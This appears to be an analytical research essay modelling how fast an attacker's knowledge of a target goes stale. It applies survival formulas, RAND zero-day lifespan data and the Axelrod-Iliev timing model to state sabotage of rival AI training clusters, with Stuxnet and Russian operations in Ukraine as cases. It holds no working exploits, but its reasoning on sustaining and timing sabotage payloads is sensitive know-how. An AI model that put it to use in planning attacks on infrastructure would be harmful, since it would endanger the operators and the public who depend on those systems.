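$$S(t) = e^{-t/\tau_1} \times e^{-t/\tau_2} \times \dots = \exp\left(-t \sum_i \frac{1}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Take a payload for an AI cluster that depends on the type of chip, the version of the developer's networking software and the settings of the training program. Assume that these last 24, 12 and 6 months on average. The lifetimes are round numbers for the sake of the example, and nobody has published measurements for a frontier cluster. After six months, the chance that all three facts still hold is

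$$\exp\left(-6\left(\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6}\right)\right) = e^{-1.75} \approx 17\%.$$

An industrial plant changes more slowly than an AI cluster. If we assume that a plant keeps its controllers for an average of 120 months, its piping for 60 and its make of power supply for 36, the chance that an attacker's information about all three is still correct after six months is about 73 percent. If the attacker needs only one fact, with an assumed average life of 60 months, the chance is about 90 percent.

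The number of facts a payload depends on matters as much as how quickly each one changes. The rates $1/\tau$ add up, so a set of facts goes out of date faster than any one of them. The three cluster facts together last 3.4 months on average, although the shortest-lived lasts six. Ten facts that each last five years together last six months, so a payload that needs all ten goes out of date as quickly as one that needs a single setting that lasts six months.

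Stuxnet's speed payload depended on fewer facts about Natanz than its pressure payload did, so it would have been more likely to keep working if everything there had changed at the same pace. But Iran kept switching converter suppliers, which made the speed payload more likely to go out of date. In an AI cluster, code that only crashes machines may depend on little more than the driver, while code that quietly spoils a model depends on many more facts.

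The model also assumes that the attacker's information was correct to begin with. If the chance of that was 80 percent, the 17 percent figure falls to 14 percent.

### Facts that change together

A new GPU generation usually comes with a new driver, new libraries and often a new network, so everything an attacker knew about the old ones may become outdated within a week.

The simple formula assumes that facts change independently, so it underestimates the attacker's chances when one upgrade changes several at once. Suppose three facts each last six months on average. If they change independently, the chance that all three hold after six months is $e^{-3}$, or 5 percent. If one upgrade always changes all three together, the chance is $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent. But when that upgrade comes, the attacker has to relearn all three facts, whereas with independent changes there is usually only one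 to relearn at a time.

Changes are also not equally likely in every month. When a developer pins software versions, changes happen mostly between training runs, so knowing when the run started is more useful to an attacker than knowing how old the information is.

In other cases, something that has already lasted a long time tends to keep lasting. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) examines how long flaws survive in Maven, a system for sharing Java software. The repair times had long tails, and the researchers rejected the exponential curve used in the simple formula because it fitted so badly. Flaws also lasted longer when they sat deeper in a chain of dependent packages. AI software has similar chains, so a weakness at the bottom may last much longer than the release schedule at the top suggests.

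Some changes to the target don't matter to the attacker, because a tool can tolerate small differences, as fast16's rules did. The lifetimes in the model should therefore measure the time until a change breaks the payload. The attacker can lengthen that time by writing more tolerant code.

### Keeping the information fresh

Continuing access shortens $t$, because $t$ is counted from the last update. If a source reports every month and the attacker can adapt immediately, the cluster facts are at most a month old, and the chance that all three still hold is at least 75 percent. fast16's makers were working this way if Symantec is right that they kept adding rules as their targets changed versions.

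Adapting always takes time, though, and an attacker can lose a source when an employee changes jobs or a security team closes an account. If access lasts 18 months on average and losing it ends the operation, the chance of keeping access for six months is 72 percent, and the chance that access and all three facts survive is about 54 percent. That is still three times the figure for an attacker who looked only once.

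An attacker can also write code that checks the target before acting, as Stuxnet's did. If the target no longer matches the attacker's information, the code does nothing instead of causing a visible accident, so the attacker may get another try.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on fresh information about the target. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that this deterrence stays stable only if states can both see into and disrupt each other's AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. They think both visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. But a rival can learn very little about a cluster's settings from its chips.

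### How long secret flaws last

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The best-known measurement of how long zero-days last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study led by Ablon. The study describes 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND gave the group the code name BUSBY and treated its collection as a stand-in for a government's.

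Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so RAND used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a statistical method that accounts for such unfinished cases. It estimated an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws had become public within 1.51 years, and a quarter were still secret after 9.53. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the group's flaws. Some flaws disappeared because programmers rewrote the code around them without knowing they were there.

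The simple survival formula fits these figures fairly well. With a mean of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of flaws survive past 9.6 years, which is very close to RAND's figure. It also predicts that the first quarter are gone after 2.0 years, but the true figure was 1.5, so young flaws died faster than the formula implies.

On these numbers, a zero-day has a 93 percent chance of lasting six months, and would stay useful longer than any fact on the assumed list for an AI cluster. An attacker might still be able to get in long after the payload had stopped matching the target. Building the exploit took a month or less in over 70 percent of cases.

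The study covers one group's collection, and Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about rival spies finding them in private. GitHub, the code-hosting company, found in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that flaws in open-source software went undetected for about four years, but acknowledged that its method probably overstated the time.

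In a later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues took a different approach. They gathered 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022, most of which attackers had already exploited. For each flaw, they counted the days from the last major release before its discovery to the release of a patch.

| Type of software | Flaws | Median days | Mean days |
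|---|---|---|---|
| Home networking equipment | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |
| Company networks and email servers | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 |
| Desktop operating systems, including Linux | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Desktop software, including browsers | 98 | 63 | 126 |

These times are far shorter than 6.9 years, mainly because the studies measure different things. A flaw may be much older than the last major release, and flaws already caught in use are likely to be shorter-lived. The figures also leave out the time users take to install the patch. None of the categories covers GPU software, and a cluster contains both Linux machines and network equipment, whose medians differ by a factor of six. The rows for industrial controls and networks are especially uncertain because their samples are small.

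### When to use a tool that will not last

A state with a working tool has to decide whether to use it now or keep it. Using the tool may expose it, but if the state waits, the target may fix the weakness it exploits. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically.

They describe a tool by two probabilities. Persistence, $P$, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the owner does not use it this year. Stealth, $S$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it this year. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of what future stakes will be. The best policy is to use the tool whenever the stakes reach a threshold, $T$.

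Let $q$ be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any one year, $G$ the average gain when they do, and $w$ a discount for gains that come later. The value of the tool, $V$, is then

$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV.$$

The left-hand part covers the years when the owner uses the tool, gains $G$ and may be able to use it again. The right-hand part covers the years of waiting. Solving for $V$ gives

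$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P - S)}.$$

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll, from 1 to 6, sets the stakes each year. With $P = 0.8$, $S = 0.4$ and $w = 0.9$, an owner who uses the tool only on a 5 or a 6 has $q = 1/3$ and $G = 5.5$, so the tool is worth 4.58. Using it on a 3 or higher raises that to 5.77, the maximum. If $P$ falls to 0.1 and $S$ to 0.05, the best policy is to use the tool on any roll. If $P$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.5, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher.

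High Persistence therefore favors waiting, while high Stealth favors early use, because a tool that survives use can be used again. Rare but enormous stakes also favor waiting. If the payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the best threshold for using the tool with $P = 0.8$ moves from a roll of 3 to a roll of 4.

The survival model gives a rough value for Persistence, the chance that every necessary fact still holds after 12 months. It is 3 percent for the cluster facts, 53 percent for the plant facts and 82 percent for the single stable fact. If Stealth is half of Persistence in each case, the best thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The owner of the cluster tool should therefore use it whatever the stakes, even with payoffs that run up to 32.

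This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, under which a state keeps its tool in reserve until a rival comes close to superintelligence. The stakes would be highest then, but a tool with a 3 percent chance of surviving the year would almost certainly be useless by that point, so the state would have to keep rebuilding it. The model leaves out a lot, though. It describes only one side, and it accounts for retaliation only if the owner subtracts it from the expected gain. If the owner fears retaliation enough, the right choice could be never to use the tool.

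### Axelrod and Iliev on Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet had low Persistence because it relied on four zero-day exploits, any of which someone might have found. Its Stealth was good, since it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because a delay was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than after. All three are reasons to use it as soon as possible, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that this is apparently what happened.

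Their estimate of Persistence is hard to square with the evidence they cite. They report that other researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws in three years. At that rate, the chance that four such flaws would all escape rediscovery for a year is more than 90 percent. With RAND's average flaw life of 6.9 years, the chance is about 56 percent. The pressure payload did not depend on the Windows flaws, and the cascade layout it relied on lasted about six years.

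The conclusion could still be right, because good Stealth and high stakes are enough to justify using a tool early. But nobody outside the operation knows when the makers had it working, so the timing is poor evidence for the model.

Axelrod and Iliev add that the worm's makers may have miscalculated the gain because they did not expect it to escape. Its discovery weakened the norm against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted the owners of critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. They count the alert as a benefit because it pushed owners to take their own weaknesses seriously.

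Axelrod and Iliev apply the same reasoning to an economic weapon. In 2010 China halted its exports of rare-earth materials after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, and then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. China's hold on the market would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, so Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early. Cutting off a rival's AI chips may have a similar drawback, because it gives the rival a reason to build its own.

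### Who can afford to replace them

Cyberweapons lose their ability to do harm much sooner than conventional weapons do. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets (2018) argues that how long they last depends on the kind of flaw, access and payload involved and on the characteristics of the attacker and defender. He concludes that their short lifespan favors great powers, changes states' incentives to cooperate on cyberweapons and means these weapons should be funded differently. It may also help explain why states use cyberweapons less than cyber-espionage tools.

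Tierney and colleagues estimated that the US Marine Corps would have to spend about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. If minor software updates were enough to break the weapons, the cost could reach about $625 million. They call these figures rough and based them on the prices a broker offered for exploits.

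What a deterrent state needs is a tool that works on whatever day the crisis comes. Suppose a tool works for $L$ months on average and takes $R$ months to rebuild after it fails. Ignoring changes to the target during the rebuilding, the share of time that the state has a working tool is

$$\frac{L}{L + R}.$$

The facts about the cluster all stay true for 3.4 months, so a state that needs six months to rebuild its tool has a working one only 36 percent of the time. If it can rebuild in one month, the share rises to 77 percent. The facts about the plant all stay true for 19 months, so the share is 76 percent even with a six-month rebuild. A rich state can also maintain several tools that exploit different weaknesses, so that one upgrade doesn't break them all.

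### Speed, intensity and control

More preparation makes an attack more precise but leaves more time for the target to change. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes a broader trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how severe the effect is with how many systems it reaches. Control is how firmly the attacker holds the target system and how well the attacker can direct what happens there.

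Maschmeyer argues that improving speed, intensity or control usually worsens the other two. An attacker who works faster has less time for reconnaissance and so makes more mistakes. Reaching more systems raises the chance that a victim notices. Keeping tight control takes more study, and an attacker who also wants intense effects slows to what Maschmeyer calls a "glacial pace". He notes that Stuxnet took five years to develop.

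His main evidence is Russia's campaign against Ukraine, including four operations whose durations are listed below. The last three columns apply the assumed lifetimes to those durations, as if the attackers had gathered all their intelligence on the first day.

| Operation | Duration | Effect | Cluster facts still true | Plant facts still true | One stable fact still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
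| Election interference, 2014 | 3 months | Partial, reversed within 20 hours | 42% | 85% | 95% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting loss of data, collateral damage | 17% | 73% | 90% |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Reversed within 6 hours | 0.4% | 37% | 73% |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial, reversed within 75 minutes | Under 0.1% | 19% | 60% |
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Damaged centrifuges | Under 0.1% | 4% | 37% |

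Real attackers update their information, so the percentages measure how much they depend on fresh information. An operation that took 31 months against a power grid would be hopeless against a cluster with the assumed lifetimes unless the attackers had a source inside for most of that time. Staying inside a target for that long also risks discovery, and by Maschmeyer's account Ukraine discovered both power grid operations early.

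Jason Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer's verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Few goals would be more important or urgent than stopping a rival from building superintelligence. If Maschmeyer is right, sabotage would be least dependable when a state most wanted it, and a state would do better to start early and aim for small delays.

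Some of the slowness may come from the attackers' habits. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months to do work it could do in hours because it inherited a patient style from the National Security Agency. If so, a better-organized agency could shorten $t$ without new technology, though not the time an insider needs to gain trust.

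### What AI changes

AI can speed up both preparation and the pace at which information expires, and the model shows how the two combine. If AI makes an attacker's preparation $a$ times as fast and makes every fact expire $b$ times as fast, the chance of success becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{b}{a}\, t \sum_i \frac{1}{\tau_i}\right).$$

If both double in speed, the chance that the facts about the cluster still hold stays at 17 percent. If only the preparation speeds up, from six months to three, the chance rises to 42 percent.

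AI will not speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose that four of the six months go to studying code and writing the tool, and two to rehearsing and putting it in place. If AI does the code work ten times as fast, the total falls to 2.4 months and the chance rises to 50 percent. Even instant code work would raise the chance only to 56 percent, because the other two months remain. If the target's engineers also used AI to change their systems twice as often, the chance after 2.4 months would drop to 25 percent.

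AI models can already analyze malicious code, as SentinelOne's test with fast16 showed, and this helps both attackers and defenders. A defender who captures a malicious program has to work out what it does before fixing the vulnerability it used. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that this delay gives the attacker time to use the weapon again, contrary to the common view that it works only once. AI should shorten the delay, which in Axelrod and Iliev's terms means lower Stealth.

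Defenders also have an advantage with private software. Anyone can use an AI model to analyze PyTorch's public code, but only the developer can do this with its in-house tooling, unless someone steals it. A spy who stole a large body of private code could use AI to understand it much faster than before.

Repair has not sped up as much as discovery. *SoK* (2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to suppliers, gives suppliers 120 days to fix them. The median in the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, though the data cover only six weeks and 28 cases. Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser faster. Its median for reports from outsiders was 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for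 reports that credited an AI system. Those reports may be quicker to resolve because they are clearer or concern simpler mistakes.

According to *SoK*, three suppliers shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. They are therefore more likely to fix an attacker's secret flaw as part of a general clean-up, even if each repair takes as long as before.

Not every project can fix flaws as fast as they are reported. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn that AI can produce reports on open-source software at machine speed, while the volunteers and small teams who check them gain no extra time or money. Automated testing had caused a similar backlog before language models. Within 90 days, developers fixed 71 percent of the flaws reported by OSS-Fuzz, a testing service for open-source projects, but only 26 percent of those reported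 from 2019 to 2023 by syzbot, which tests the core of the Linux operating system. Most AI servers run Linux, so its backlog matters more to a cluster than Chrome's speed does.

AI therefore shortens the search for a flaw more clearly than it shortens the delays that follow. Even if someone found every flaw on the day a programmer introduced it, a supplier that took 148 days to release a patch would leave systems exposed for nearly five months before operators could install it.

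The RAND figures come from a time when people did nearly all the searching, so they probably overstate how long a secret flaw lasts now. If the chance that somebody else finds and discloses a given flaw has risen from 5.7 percent a year to an assumed 30 percent, the chance that four flaws all stay secret for a year falls from 79 percent to 24 percent. Two agencies that use similar AI models might also tend to find the same flaws, which would make rediscovery even more common.

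Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, expect the attacker to have the advantage. They attribute the limits on the speed, intensity and control of cyber operations to human capacity, meaning how fast analysts study targets, how many campaigns a team can run and how quickly it can replace a tool after use. AI could loosen all of these limits, and a campaign that struck faster than the victim recovered might make temporary damage effectively permanent. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds AI for attacking computer systems, and so has an interest in the forecast. Their case is strongest on replacing tools, because tools are perishable and an attacker who rebuilds them faster has a working one for more of the year. It is weaker on control, because an attacker who writes code faster still has to learn how the target has arranged its cluster.

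*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects and concludes that they are too varied to say overall whether attackers or defenders benefit. The effect on timing is clearer. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the owner of a secret flaw has a stronger reason to use it soon when more people are searching for flaws, because it is less likely to last. AI greatly increases that searching, so a government that fears its tool will stop working within months may decide to sabotage a rival's training run well before that project poses any danger.
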